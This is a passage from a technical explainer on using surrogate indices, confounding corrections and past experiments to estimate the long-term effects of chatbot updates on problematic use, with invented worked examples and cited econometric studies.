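The natural remedy is to measure more channels, which Athey and colleagues illustrate with online advertising. Suppose a retailer uses clicks on an advertisement as a surrogate for purchases. Its past advertisements were informative, so the people who clicked were often interested in the product, and many bought it. The retailer then tries a clickbait advertisement, which gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product. An index based on clicks alone would predict a jump in sales. If the retailer also records how long people spend on its website, it will probably notice that the new visitors leave quickly, and the prediction will improve.

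A chatbot that sends more notifications could mislead a company in the same way, because people might open the app more often without becoming more attached to it. Recording the length of each conversation as well would help. Several imperfect measures of the same thing are also better than one. In another of Athey and colleagues' examples, a written and an oral exam each capture part of a pupil's skill, and using both reduces the error but may not eliminate it. But extra measures can't capture a channel that opens after the trial, such as attachment to memories that the chatbot doesn't yet have in week four.

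### Hidden causes of both the surrogate and the harm

Surrogacy can fail even when an update has no direct effect on the later score, if something the company hasn't measured affects both the surrogate and that score. Suppose half the users are going through a lonely spell, and the company doesn't know which half. Loneliness adds four minutes of daily use and, separately, 0.3 points to the twelve-month score. Each minute of daily use adds 0.025 points, and the update affects the score only by adding four minutes.

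| | Old version | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Not lonely | 28 minutes, score 20.0 | 32 minutes, score 20.1 |
| Lonely | 32 minutes, score 20.4 | 36 minutes, score 20.5 |

Earlier users resemble the people in the old-version column. Among them, those who spent four more minutes scored 0.4 points higher on average, so the company gets its coefficient of 0.1 points per minute and predicts that the update will add 0.4 points. The true effect is 0.1 points, because most of the difference in scores between light and heavy users came from loneliness.

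The table also shows why this violates surrogacy. Among people who chat for 32 minutes, everyone on the old version is lonely and will score 20.4, while everyone on the update is not lonely and will score 20.1. The version therefore helps to predict the score even when the minutes are known. If a person on the old version chats as much as a person on the update, something other than the update must account for it, and that may well be loneliness. Statisticians call minutes a *collider* here because both the version and loneliness affect it. Comparing people with equal minutes creates a link between these two causes, even though a computer assigned the versions at random. The hidden cause also violates comparability, because people with 32 minutes score 20.25 on average in the trial but 20.4 in the records.

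Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, consider this problem extremely common. Their example is video streaming (all three worked at Netflix). People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so an index built on viewing overstates how much a change to the service will help retain customers. With chatbots, the error could go either way. For example, free time might lead people both to chat more and to see more of their friends, which would make heavy use look safer than it is.

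Adding surrogates may not help with a hidden cause. The company could record messages, sessions and late-night use as well as minutes, but loneliness probably affects all of these. It would do better to measure loneliness itself, preferably before the trial, so that it can compare lonely users with other lonely users. This would still miss causes that arise later, such as a bereavement in week two, and causes nobody thought to ask about. The company could also use data from past experiments that assigned users to groups at random, because loneliness did not produce the differences in minutes between those groups.

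Athey and colleagues prove that surrogacy holds if treatment is randomly assigned, the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome, and the surrogates and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause. A company defending surrogacy therefore needs an argument against unmeasured common causes as well as a long list of surrogates.

### The surrogate paradox

Predictions from surrogates can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined the *surrogate paradox* as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several of the formal criteria statisticians had proposed. People also use the term when improvement in the surrogate is only correlated with better outcomes,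 as with the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but increased deaths.

VanderWeele (2013) showed that the paradox can arise in only three ways. Two of them could apply to an update that reduces daily use in a population where heavier users tend to have more trouble later. The update might have a harmful direct effect that outweighs the benefit of fewer minutes, as the growing memory could. Or loneliness might cause both the heavy use and the later trouble, while chatting itself is mildly comforting, so cutting the minutes would only take away the comfort. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute the paradox to unobserved causes of this kind.

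The remaining possibility is that the update improves the surrogate for people who benefit little from the change and worsens it for people who are harmed a lot by it. Imagine ten users who each chat for 40 minutes a day. Each daily minute up to an hour adds 0.1 points to a user's later score, and each minute beyond that adds 0.5. With the update, nine of them cut back to 30 minutes and one goes up to 100. Average use falls from 40 to 37 minutes, and at 0.1 points per minute the company predicts an improvement of 0.3 points. The nine do improve by 1 point each, but the tenth user's score rises by 22 points, 2 for the minutes up to an hour and 20 for the rest, so the average score gets worse by 1.3 points.

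This example can satisfy surrogacy if only minutes matter and chance decides which user increases them. An index that allowed for the steeper slope beyond an hour would correctly predict the rise of 1.3 points, provided that some earlier users had chatted for 100 minutes, but a straight-line index would not. Bibaut and colleagues describe a case in which the people affected differ from the start. A streaming service greatly increases viewing among customers who were unlikely to leave and slightly reduces it among customers who were close to leaving, so total viewing rises while retention falls.

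*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) restates three conditions, from work by Parast and others, that together rule out the paradox. In terms of the chatbot, they are:

1. On either version, people who chat less do at least as well later.
2. The update shifts the whole distribution of minutes downwards, so that whatever limit one picks, no more people exceed it with the update than without.
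3. Among people with the same minutes, those with the update do at least as well later as those without.

By condition 3, people with the update do at least as well as people would on the old version with the same minutes. By conditions 1 and 2, people on the old version with those minutes would do at least as well as the actual old-version group, who chat more. Condition 2 fails for the ten users because one of them exceeds an hour with the update and none did before. A harmful direct effect or a hidden cause can violate condition 3.

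The company can check condition 2 at the end of week four, and should look at the heaviest users as well as the average. Checking condition 3 requires twelve-month scores from people on both versions. A team might check it in an earlier trial, but *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) warns that the result applies to the next trial only if the link between surrogate and outcome in each treatment group stays exactly the same from one trial to the next, which it calls unlikely. The conditions are stricter than necessary, so failing one doesn't show that the update is harmful.

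### Why two samples can't test the assumptions

Athey and colleagues prove that, apart from the overlap requirements, their assumptions have no testable implications in the two-sample setting. No amount of this kind of data could contradict the other assumptions, because the company knows which version each person in the trial received and the later scores of the people in the records, but never both for the same person.

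The proof fills in the missing data. Each earlier user gets a version drawn at random, with the odds found in the trial among people with the same surrogates and characteristics. Each trial participant gets a twelve-month score drawn from earlier users with the same surrogates and characteristics. The completed dataset agrees with everything the company observed, and it satisfies surrogacy and comparability because the filled-in values depend only on the surrogates and characteristics. This works with any two samples that overlap, so the real data are always compatible with the assumptions.

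The assumption can be seriously violated without the short-run data showing it. In the memory example, the company's week-four data look the same whether the memory later adds 1 point or nothing. Even an index that predicted earlier users' scores almost perfectly would not rule out a violation, because none of those users had the update.

To test surrogacy, the company needs people whose version, surrogates and later score are all known. It could keep both groups of the trial on their assigned versions for the full year, or follow up the participants in an older experiment. It would then regress the later score on the surrogates, the prior characteristics and the version. If surrogacy holds, the coefficient on the version should differ from zero only by chance. To test comparability, the company would pool the two samples and run a similar regression, replacing the version with an indicator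 of which sample each person came from.

Athey and colleagues ran both tests on the Californian job-training programme, where they had nine years of employment records. The programme raised the average employment rate by 0.064. With only the first quarter's results as surrogates, the coefficient on the programme was 0.052, so those results captured little of the effect. With six quarters it fell to 0.004, which could easily be chance. The evidence for comparability was weaker. With six quarters of surrogates, people at the trial site still had an average employment rate 0.011 lower than similar people elsewhere, a small difference but too large to be chance.

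A coefficient near zero can also mislead, because a small study may fail to detect a direct effect, or a direct effect and a hidden cause may cancel out. And the test applies only to the treatment people received. If the company follows up last year's update and finds no sign of a direct effect, this year's update could still have one, for example because it gives the system a longer memory.

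## Computing the linear surrogate index step by step

If the company assumes surrogacy and comparability, the calculation takes one regression, a prediction for each participant and a subtraction.

### The procedure

Suppose the company now uses two surrogates measured in week four, daily minutes with the chatbot and daily minutes with other people. It also uses one prior characteristic, loneliness before the trial. The numbers below are again invented and replace the earlier ones.

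The company measures everything in *standard deviations*, a unit for how far people typically differ from the average. Among earlier users, one standard deviation is 20 minutes of chatbot use and 60 minutes of time with others. The company has to divide by the same 20 and 60 in the trial. If the standard deviation of chatbot use among trial participants were only 10 minutes and the company divided by that, it would count a rise of 6 minutes as 0.60 standard deviations instead of 0.30 and double the harm it predicts from extra use.

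1. In the observational sample, the company regresses the twelve-month score on the surrogates and the prior characteristic. Suppose the best fit is:

   predicted score = 20 + 4 × daily use − 6 × time with others + 5 × earlier loneliness

The 4 and the −6 are the *weights*. Among earlier users who were equally lonely and spent equal time with others, those whose daily use was one standard deviation higher scored 4 points higher a year later.

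2. The company applies this equation to every participant in the new trial, ignoring which version they have. Someone of average loneliness who is one standard deviation above average in daily use and half of one below average in time with others gets 20 + 4 + 3 = 27.

3. The company averages the predictions in each group and subtracts.

| | Daily use | Time with others | Earlier loneliness | Average prediction |
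|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.0 |
| Update | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 21.8 |

The company therefore predicts that the update will raise the average problematic-use score at twelve months by 1.8 points. *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, a World Bank guide by David McKenzie, calculates this difference with a second regression, as the coefficient from regressing the predicted score on an indicator for the treatment. If some participants were more likely than others to get the update, the company would also weight each participant by one divided by their chance of getting the version they got.

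### Weights times effects

With a linear index, the company can reach the same answer without predicting anyone's score. Write γ₀ for the constant in the regression, γ_S for the weights and γ_X for the coefficients on prior characteristics. A bar means a group average, with 1 for the update and 0 for the old version. The average prediction in group w is

γ₀ + γ_S·S̄_w + γ_X·X̄_w

Subtracting one group from the other removes the constant and leaves

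γ_S·(S̄₁ − S̄₀) + γ_X·(X̄₁ − X̄₀)

Randomisation makes the last term zero apart from chance. What remains is each weight multiplied by the update's effect on that surrogate, as Athey and colleagues show:

4 × 0.30 + (−6) × (−0.10) = 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8

In any one trial, chance will leave some imbalance between the groups. If people with the update were 0.04 standard deviations lonelier to begin with, the last term would add 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points that the update didn't cause. The company can remove this error by including earlier loneliness in the step 3 regression.

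The sum also shows that two-thirds of the prediction comes from extra use and one-third from less time with other people. Platforms value this breakdown. At the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, participants agreed that decision-makers often need to know why an index moved, and that they lose trust in one nobody can explain. Participants generally preferred simple indices for this reason.

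The split describes the index, but it is weak evidence of what causes the harm, because each weight depends on which other surrogates are in the regression. A coding tutorial on the site d2cml-ai shows this with simulated records modelled on the Californian job-training programme. It uses employment in the early quarters to predict average employment over nine years. With six quarters in the regression, the sixth has by far the largest weight, 0.228. With twelve quarters, the sixth quarter's weight falls to 0.056 and the twelfth has the largest, 0.217. The latest quarter has the largest weight in both regressions because it stands in for all the quarters after it. Hidden common causes can also distort the weights.

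### The error on the prediction

The 1.8 has two sources of chance error. The trial measures the effects on the surrogates imperfectly, and the records give only estimates of the weights. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, give a formula that adds the two. If all the errors are independent, it becomes

variance = Σ (weight × error of effect)² + Σ (effect × error of weight)²

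where the standard error is the square root of the variance.

Suppose the standard error of each effect is 0.03 standard deviations, which requires about 2,200 people per group. The trial's contribution to the variance is (4 × 0.03)² + (6 × 0.03)² = 0.0468, so if the company knew the weights exactly, the standard error would be about 0.22 points. Now suppose the weights have standard errors of 0.5 and 0.8. They add (0.30 × 0.5)² + (0.10 × 0.8)² = 0.0289 to the variance. The total variance is 0.0757, which gives a standard error of about 0.28 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 1.3 to 2.3 points.

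A larger trial would shrink only the first part. Even with millions of participants, the standard error couldn't fall below 0.17 unless the company also found more records.

Statistical software can easily understate the standard error. The d2cml-ai tutorial regresses the predicted outcome on the treatment and prints the standard error from that regression, which treats the predictions as measured outcomes. In the invented example, this method would give a standard error of about 0.22 instead of 0.28.

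The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the same participants supply both surrogates and people who chat a lot may see less of others. If the correlation between the two surrogates is −0.3, a chance excess of heavy users in the update group will tend to come with a chance shortage of time with others, and both push the prediction up. The standard error then rises to about 0.30. The full formula from Lal and colleagues allows for such correlations but assumes that nobody is in both samples, so the company should remove trial participants from its records or use a version of the formula that accounts for the overlap.

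### Why the index can be more precise than the harm itself

If the company had waited a year and compared actual scores, its estimate could well have been less precise. By month twelve some participants will have lost a job, fallen ill or started a relationship, and these events will affect their scores. The events will be unevenly split between the groups by chance, which adds noise to the comparison. The index excludes most of this variation because it contains only the part of the later score that week-four behaviour and prior characteristics predict.

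Suppose that, among people who were equally lonely beforehand, twelve-month scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 2,200 people per group, a comparison of actual scores would have a standard error of 0.45. The predictions vary much less, with a standard deviation of about 7.2 points (the square root of 4² + 6²), so the standard error is 0.22, or 0.28 with the error in the weights. If surrogacy and comparability hold and the weights are known exactly, the rule is

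error with the index ÷ error with actual scores = √R²

where R² is the share of the variation in later scores that the surrogates account for, here 23%.

A surrogate index can improve precision enough to be worth using even when the long-run outcome is available. Athey and colleagues report that six quarters of results from the job-training programme would have predicted its effect on average employment over nine years with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

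By the same rule, worse surrogates give a smaller standard error. If the surrogates accounted for only 4% of the variation in later scores, the standard error from the trial would be 0.09. An index that predicted nothing would give everyone the same score, so its estimated effect and standard error would both be zero.

Something similar happened when Athey and colleagues used only the first quarter of results from the job-training programme. The index predicted that the programme would raise the employment rate by 0.011 (standard error 0.003), but the measured effect was 0.064 (standard error 0.012). The prediction was about a sixth of the measured effect, although its smaller standard error made it look four times as precise.

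Most of the gain in precision comes from assuming surrogacy, and very little comes from the extra data. In the HIV trial that Liu and colleagues reanalysed, using the week-20 cell count without assuming that the treatment's whole effect passed through it reduced the standard error only from 9.60 to 9.21. Assuming surrogacy reduced it to 3.9. Liu and colleagues estimated that the failure of surrogacy should cause a bias of −31.2 cells, close to the actual gap of −30.6 between the estimates with and without the assumption.

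If the longer memory adds a direct effect of 1 point, the true effect is 2.8 points, which is outside the interval from 1.3 to 2.3. Recruiting more people would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 1.8.

McKenzie gives an example from his work on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. A subsidy might raise employment at ages 23 and 24 only among women who work only when they have it. Older records would show that women employed at those ages are usually employed at 30, but most of those women would have worked without a subsidy. An index built on early employment would therefore predict a lasting benefit for women who stop working when the subsidy ends, and in a large trial the prediction would be very precise.

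### When some long-run outcomes are already known

People often join a trial over several months, so the earliest participants may reach month twelve before the others. The company can use these early participants' actual scores to correct the index. Suppose the index predicts an effect of 1.8 points for all participants and 1.9 for the early ones, but the effect calculated from the early participants' actual scores is 3.0. The index was 1.1 points too low for the early participants, so the corrected estimate for all participants is 1.8 + 1.1 = 2.9.

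Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*. A refined version, PPI++, gives the predictions less weight when they are poor. If the people with known outcomes are a random subset of the trial, the method doesn't need surrogacy. Its main drawback is lower precision, because the correction depends on a small group.

Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, compared seven methods in simulations and on real marketing data. The surrogate index was by far the most efficient when surrogacy held, but its intervals became unreliable under moderate violations. In data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers, the index was biased by 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the correct effect only 7.2% of the time. A test comparing the index with PPI++ detected a discrepancy in only 11% of random splits of the data, so it would usually have missed the bias. Chen recommends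 PPI++ as the main analysis in this setting and the surrogate index as a check on it.

PPI++'s intervals contained the correct effect only 85% of the time in a sample of 30,000 people, few of whom had bought anything, and a severe harm could be as rare as those purchases. The earliest participants may also differ from later ones. Most importantly, a company that must decide in week four has no twelve-month scores from the trial, so it can use PPI++ only to revise its estimate later.

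Liu and colleagues propose averaging an estimate that relies on surrogacy with one that doesn't, and choosing the weights from the data. In the HIV trial, the surrogacy-based estimate had a weight of only 8%. The method also requires long-run outcomes from the trial.

### The surrogate score

Athey and colleagues also describe how to make the same prediction by reweighting the earlier users instead of predicting the participants' scores. The *surrogate score*, written r in the formula for the surrogacy error, is the chance that a participant with given surrogates and characteristics has the update.

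Suppose half of all earlier users were heavy users, who averaged 26 points at twelve months, and half were light users, who averaged 20. In the trial, heavy users make up 50% of the people on the old version and 60% of those with the update. The company weights its records of earlier users to match each trial group. To match the update group, it counts each heavy user as 1.2 people and each light user as 0.8, which gives an average score of 23.6. The records already match the old-version group, so the average there is 23.0. The predicted effect is the difference, 0.6 points. The index would give the same result, since the share of heavy users is 10 percentage points higher with the update and heavy users score 6 points more (0.10 × 6 = 0.6).

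With many surrogates, the company would estimate the score with a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. It would use a second logistic regression to estimate how likely a person with given surrogates is to come from the trial instead of the records. The company never has to model the harm, which is useful when the harm is hard to predict with a regression. It can also use the same weights to study several harms.

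But if the update produces behaviour that was rare among earlier users, a few of those users will get very large weights and largely determine the estimate. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that the index is also more convenient for studying subgroups. Each participant has a predicted score, so the company can average the scores separately for teenagers or for people who were lonely beforehand.

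### Combining both in a doubly robust estimator

A regression that fits badly gives a bad index, and a bad model of who has the update gives a bad surrogate score. The *influence-function estimator* uses both, and in large samples it is correct if either the outcome predictions or the models of treatment and sample membership are right. Statisticians call this property double robustness. For a trial with equal odds, the estimator starts from the index and adds

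average over earlier users of v × (4r − 2) × (actual score − predicted score)

The factor v gives more weight to earlier users who resemble the trial participants. The factor 4r − 2 is positive for earlier users whose surrogate values are more common with the update, and negative for those whose values are more common with the old version.

Suppose harm rises steeply beyond an hour of daily use, but the company has fitted a straight line. In that case, earlier users who chatted for more than an hour a day did worse than predicted. If the update leads more people to chat for that long, r is above one half for such users, and the correction raises the predicted harm.

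An early version of the paper by Athey and colleagues gave the wrong formula for this estimator. Chen and Ritzwoller (2022), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, found the error and derived the correct formula. The published paper by Athey and colleagues contains the correction, but code written from the early drafts may not. The main formulas in Chen and Ritzwoller estimate the effect for people like those in the observational sample. A company that wants the effect for people like its trial participants needs the version in Chen and Ritzwoller's supplement or the one in the published paper by Athey and colleagues.

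Chen and Ritzwoller designed their estimator for use with machine learning and add a precaution called *cross-fitting*. The company splits its data into, say, five parts, and makes the predictions for each part with models fitted on the other four. Without this step, a flexible model could partly memorise the scores it is supposed to predict, and the leftover errors in the correction would look too small.

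It's unclear how much the doubly robust estimator's extra work improves the estimate. Chen and Ritzwoller simulated data resembling those from a poverty programme in Pakistan with 854 households, using outcomes after two years to predict outcomes after three. For household assets, predicting outcomes with a regression did about as well as the doubly robust estimator. For another outcome, the doubly robust estimator had much less bias, but the typical total error was similar. They also prove that, under the assumptions and some technical conditions, every well-behaved estimator has the same precision in large samples. The reason to choose the doubly robust estimator is therefore that it protects against a badly fitting model. A company with a few surrogates and a good linear fit could reasonably use it only as a check.

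### Interactions and flexible regressions

The company can also add an *interaction* to the index, which lets the weight on a surrogate depend on a prior characteristic. Suppose the weight on daily use is 6 for lonely people and 2 for everyone else, with half the participants in each group. If the update raises everyone's use by 0.30 standard deviations, the predicted harm from extra use is still 1.2 points. But if it raises use by 0.50 among lonely people and 0.10 among the rest, the predicted harm is (6 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.10) ÷ 2 = 1.6 points, even though the average rise is still 0.30. So interactions matter most when the update has the largest effect on the people for whom use predicts the most harm.

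*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) uses a model of this kind, which is linear in the surrogates but can depend on the prior characteristics in any way. Linearity in the surrogates keeps the required sample size reasonable.

A curved index can capture thresholds such as an hour of use a day. Multiplying weights by average effects no longer works with a curved index, because the result depends on which participants changed and where they started. The company has to predict each participant's score and then average the predictions.

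When surrogates are numerous, McKenzie suggests machine-learning methods such as the *lasso*, which drops weak predictors, or random forests, which average many decision trees. Companies with usage logs can easily compute hundreds of surrogates, most of them noisy signs of a few underlying things such as attachment or isolation. Lal and colleagues show that noise in the surrogates shrinks the predicted effect towards zero. With k equally noisy measures of one underlying state, an ordinary regression captures, on average, this share of the true effect:

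k × signal variance ÷ (k × signal variance + noise variance)

If signal and noise are equally large, one questionnaire item captures half the effect and five capture 83%. Both underestimate the effect, so a harmful system would look safer than it is.

In simulations, some with many dozens of surrogates, Lal and colleagues compared ways of choosing the weights. Keeping only the ten surrogates with the largest coefficients did worst when there were several underlying states, and it got worse as they added surrogates, because some had large coefficients by chance. *Ridge regression*, which keeps every surrogate but shrinks all the weights towards zero, was among the best methods. But shrinking the weights also makes the predicted effect smaller, and the usual interval doesn't account for this.

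With two surrogates and thousands of records, the plain linear regression is the sensible starting point. If adding an interaction or a curved term changes the result substantially, the company should find out which participants account for the change.

### What the number means if the assumptions fail

None of these methods protects against a failure of surrogacy. Athey and colleagues prove that the index, the surrogate score and the influence-function estimator estimate the same quantity whether or not the assumptions hold. In a job-training study, the three methods gave 0.011, 0.010 and 0.010 from one calendar quarter of results, while the measured effect was 0.064. Agreement between them is evidence that the models fit, but not that the whole effect passes through the surrogates.

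That shared quantity is the update's effect on the index, a weighted summary of week-four behaviour. If the assumptions fail, the company can still say that the update moved people towards behaviour that, among earlier users, was followed by scores 1.8 points higher. The interval from 1.3 to 2.3 then applies to that statement and not to the harm.

The summary is still useful for deciding which updates to examine more closely, since its weights come from data rather than a manager's sense of what matters. But the company should report the effect on each surrogate next to the total, because effects can cancel out. If an update raised daily use by 0.30 standard deviations and time with other people by 0.20, the total would be 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, the same as for an update that changed nobody's behaviour.

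## Learning the weights from past users or past experiments

In the examples so far, the company learned its weights from past users, by comparing their behaviour in week four with their scores a year later. It could also learn them from past experiments, by checking whether the updates that changed early behaviour most also changed later scores most. Participants at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe preferred experiments wherever possible, but many of their organisations had run too few long ones.

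### Weights from past users

Past users are plentiful, but a regression on their records mixes up what chatting does to people with what heavy chatters are like. In the earlier example of lonely users, each extra minute of daily use added 0.025 points to the later score, yet the regression gave a weight of 0.1. With one surrogate S and one hidden cause U, the weight comes out as

weight = β + δ × Cov(S, U) ÷ Var(S)

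Here β is the true effect of a minute, δ is the separate effect of loneliness on the later score, and the fraction measures how closely loneliness and minutes go together. In that example the sum is 0.025 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1, so three-quarters of the weight came from loneliness. Adding records on a million more users would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

Controlling for everything in the database may not solve the problem. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on the number of advertisements at Pandora, a music service, which let researchers check observational estimates against the experimental result. Even with detailed controls and methods that follow the same people over time, the observational estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

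Weights from past users can also include the effects of the company's later actions. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* gives the example of a firm that keeps investing in the same customers, so the benefit of later investments looks like a benefit of early behaviour. Suppose the chatbot company offered a companion mode in month three to people who had chatted a lot in week four, and the mode added to their problems. The regression would attribute those added problems to the minutes they spent chatting in week four. If the company has since dropped the mode, its index will over-predict the harm from a new update.

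Some platforms find that such an index still leads to the right launch decisions, but a company that wants to know how much harm an update does needs the weights to be right.

### Weights from past experiments

Suppose a company chose at random which users got a past update, and kept both groups on their versions for a year. The update raised daily use by 4 minutes and the twelve-month score by 0.1 points. Dividing 0.1 by 4 gives 0.025 points per minute, which is the true effect. Loneliness doesn't distort this figure, because chance decided who got the update. Economists call the random assignment an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that changes the surrogate, is unrelated to the hidden causes, and affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

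With two surrogates, the company needs at least two such experiments. The effects on the surrogates in this invented table are in standard deviations.

| Past update | Effect on daily use | Effect on time with others | Effect on twelve-month score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | 0.00 | +0.2 points |
| B | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.9 points |

Update A changed only daily use, so the weight on use is 0.2 ÷ 0.20 = 1. Use therefore explains 0.1 of the 0.9 points for update B. The other 0.8 must come from the drop in time with others, so the weight on time with others is −4. For the new update, which raises use by 0.30 and lowers time with others by 0.10, these weights predict a rise of 0.7 points. The past-user weights of 4 and −6 predicted a rise of 1.8 points.

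The company could not have determined the two weights from update B alone. Weights of 9 and 0 fit B exactly, and so do weights of 0 and −4.5, but the first pair predicts 2.7 points for the new update and the second predicts 0.45. The company therefore needs at least as many long-run experiments as surrogates, and the experiments have to change the surrogates in different proportions. The seven measures suggested earlier would require seven experiments of a year each to fit the weights, and more to check the result.

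A company with only a few experiments could keep its past-user index and use the experiments to estimate a single scaling factor. The index predicts 0.8 points for update A and 1.6 for update B, but the actual effects were 0.2 and 0.9. The line through zero that best fits these two pairs has a slope of 0.5, which is the scaling factor. Halving the 1.8 gives 0.9, which is much closer to 0.7, although the relative weights on the two surrogates are still wrong.

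Past updates may also have affected the later score directly, rather than through the surrogates. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that a linear regression across experiments still recovers the right weights if these direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the surrogates. The index then predicts only the part of the harm that passes through the surrogates. But if the updates that lengthened use also tended to add memory, the weight on use will include some of the harm from memory. That would improve predictions for another update of the same kind, but mislead the company about one that lengthens use in some other way.

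In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) predict the long-run effect of a new experiment directly from the effects in past ones, without modelling individual users. They tested the method on 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company, using effects from the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55. It fits its regression only to past experiments whose early effects resemble those of the new one. It doesn't assume surrogacy, so it can allow for treatments that keep affecting users after the short window, as a chatbot update would. The drawback is that each experiment counts as a single observation. Hartog and colleagues say the method needs at least as many experiments as there are short-run periods in the regression, and typically many more.

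An AI developer would struggle to build such a collection, because it would have to keep a group of users on each version for a year, even though it usually replaces versions within months. The collection would also be unrepresentative. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms tend to stop obviously bad treatments early, so they have more long-run evidence on good changes than on bad ones. A company worried about harm would therefore have the least data on harmful updates.

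### Noise shared by the two estimates

With many experiments, the obvious approach is to plot each one's estimated effect on the later score against its estimated effect on minutes, and fit a line. The slope of that line is biased, for the following reason:

1. In some experiments, chance puts a few more lonely people in the update group than in the comparison group.
2. Lonely people chat more, so the estimated effect on minutes is too high in those experiments.
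3. The same people score higher a year later, so the estimated effect on the score is too high as well.
4. In other experiments chance does the opposite, and both estimates are too low.

Across experiments, the two errors therefore rise and fall together, and the line fits this pattern along with the real one. If each experiment has n people, split evenly between two groups, the formula that Bibaut and colleagues give is

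covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4 ÷ n) × covariance among individual users

The same formula holds for variances. When updates affect the score only through minutes, the fitted slope works out as an average of the true slope and the slope among individual users:

fitted slope = w × true slope + (1 − w) × slope among users

w = V ÷ (V + 4σ² ÷ n)

V is the variance of the true effects on minutes, and σ² is the variance of minutes among users. Suppose past updates typically changed daily use by about one minute (V = 1), minutes have a standard deviation of 20 among users (σ² = 400), and each experiment had n = 1,600 people. Then 4σ² ÷ n is also 1, and w is one half. If the true slope is 0.025 and the slope among users is 0.1, the fitted slope is 0.0625, which is halfway between the true slope and the confounded one the company ran experiments to avoid.

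Larger experiments help, but more experiments of the same size don't, because each one adds its own noise. With 16,000 people in each experiment, the fitted slope would be 0.032.

The bias can reverse the sign of the estimated slope. If chatting were mildly protective, with a true slope of −0.05, the slope estimated from the experiments with 1,600 people would be +0.025. Bibaut and colleagues simulate a similar case, modelled on clickbait that increases clicks but reduces purchases.

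The company can check for this problem in its own data with a placebo test that Sigerson and colleagues describe. The company takes the records from its past experiments, ignores who got each update, and randomly assigns people to two fake groups. Belonging to a fake group has no true effect, but the estimated effects from many shuffled experiments still fall along a clear line when plotted. In the invented example, the line's slope is 0.1, the same as among individual users. If the plot of the real experiments looks much like the shuffled one, most of the apparent relationship is noise.

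This bias can matter even for very large experiments. Bibaut and colleagues took 96 comparisons from Netflix's past experiments and plotted effects on a long-term metric against effects on a short-term one. When they cut each experiment down to one million users, the slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Trials of AI harms have had hundreds or thousands of participants, so the bias could be far worse unless the effects they measure are much larger.

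### Removing the shared noise

The company can estimate the noise and subtract it. In the invented example, the estimated effects on minutes have a variance of 2, and their covariance with the estimated effects on the score is 0.125. The company knows from its user records how minutes and scores vary together among individuals, so it can work out that noise contributes 1 to the variance and 0.1 to the covariance. Subtracting the noise leaves a covariance of 0.025 and a variance of 1, so the true slope is 0.025 ÷ 1 = 0.025.

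At Netflix, this correction reduced the error in the estimated covariance by about 63% (the median across sample sizes). Bibaut and colleagues measured the error against the corrected covariance from the full experiments, so the test shows that the method gives similar answers with less data, but it doesn't show that those answers are right. The method also assumes that the noise is the same in every experiment. An update that made a few people chat for hours would violate this assumption, because chat time would vary more in the group that got the update.

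*Sample splitting* avoids having to estimate the noise. The company randomly divides the people in each experiment into two halves, and estimates the effect on minutes in one half and the effect on the score in the other. The two errors come from different people, so they are no longer correlated. But if the company regresses one set of estimates on the other, noise in the estimated effects on minutes still reduces the slope, in this example from 0.025 to about 0.008. To avoid this, it also has to calculate the variance of the effects on minutes by multiplying the estimate from one half by the estimate from the other.

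The *jackknife* takes the idea further by comparing each person with an estimate based on everyone else in the same experiment. It doesn't require the noise to be the same everywhere, but the company has to process individual records from every experiment, which can be slow on a large platform. Bibaut and colleagues extend splitting to curved indices in their separate paper on confounded surrogates.

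These corrections come from research on weak instrumental variables. Regressing estimated effects on estimated effects is equivalent to two-stage least squares, a standard instrumental-variable method that is biased when each instrument has only a small effect. Another method from that research, *limited information maximum likelihood*, is more precise than noise subtraction when the updates have no direct effects, but in simulations by Bibaut and colleagues it could be extremely biased when there were direct effects. Direct effects are plausible for chatbots, so noise subtraction or the jackknife is safer.

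Day and colleagues at Meta (2026) also use past experiments as instruments, according to Sigerson and colleagues. The Meta model predicts long-run changes for new experiments and uses regularisation, which constrains the weights to avoid fitting noise. The workshop participants also mentioned using only the experiments with the largest effects, since noise matters less in those. But the weights then come from unusual changes, and a relationship that holds for large changes may not hold for small ones.

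### Methods that tolerate hidden causes

A company without many long experiments to learn from might instead try a method that allows for hidden traits in its user records. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (Imbens, Kallus and colleagues, 2022) develops one for hidden traits that affect who gets a treatment, the short-run outcomes and the long-run outcome. Loneliness would be such a trait if lonely people were more likely to switch on an optional companion mode.

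The method uses short-run measures as clues to the hidden trait. The company sorts them into three groups by time, say week one (S₁), weeks two and three (S₂), and week four (S₃). Among past users, it then looks for a formula h that satisfies

E[Y | S₁, S₂, W, X] = E[h(S₃, S₂, W, X) | S₁, S₂, W, X]

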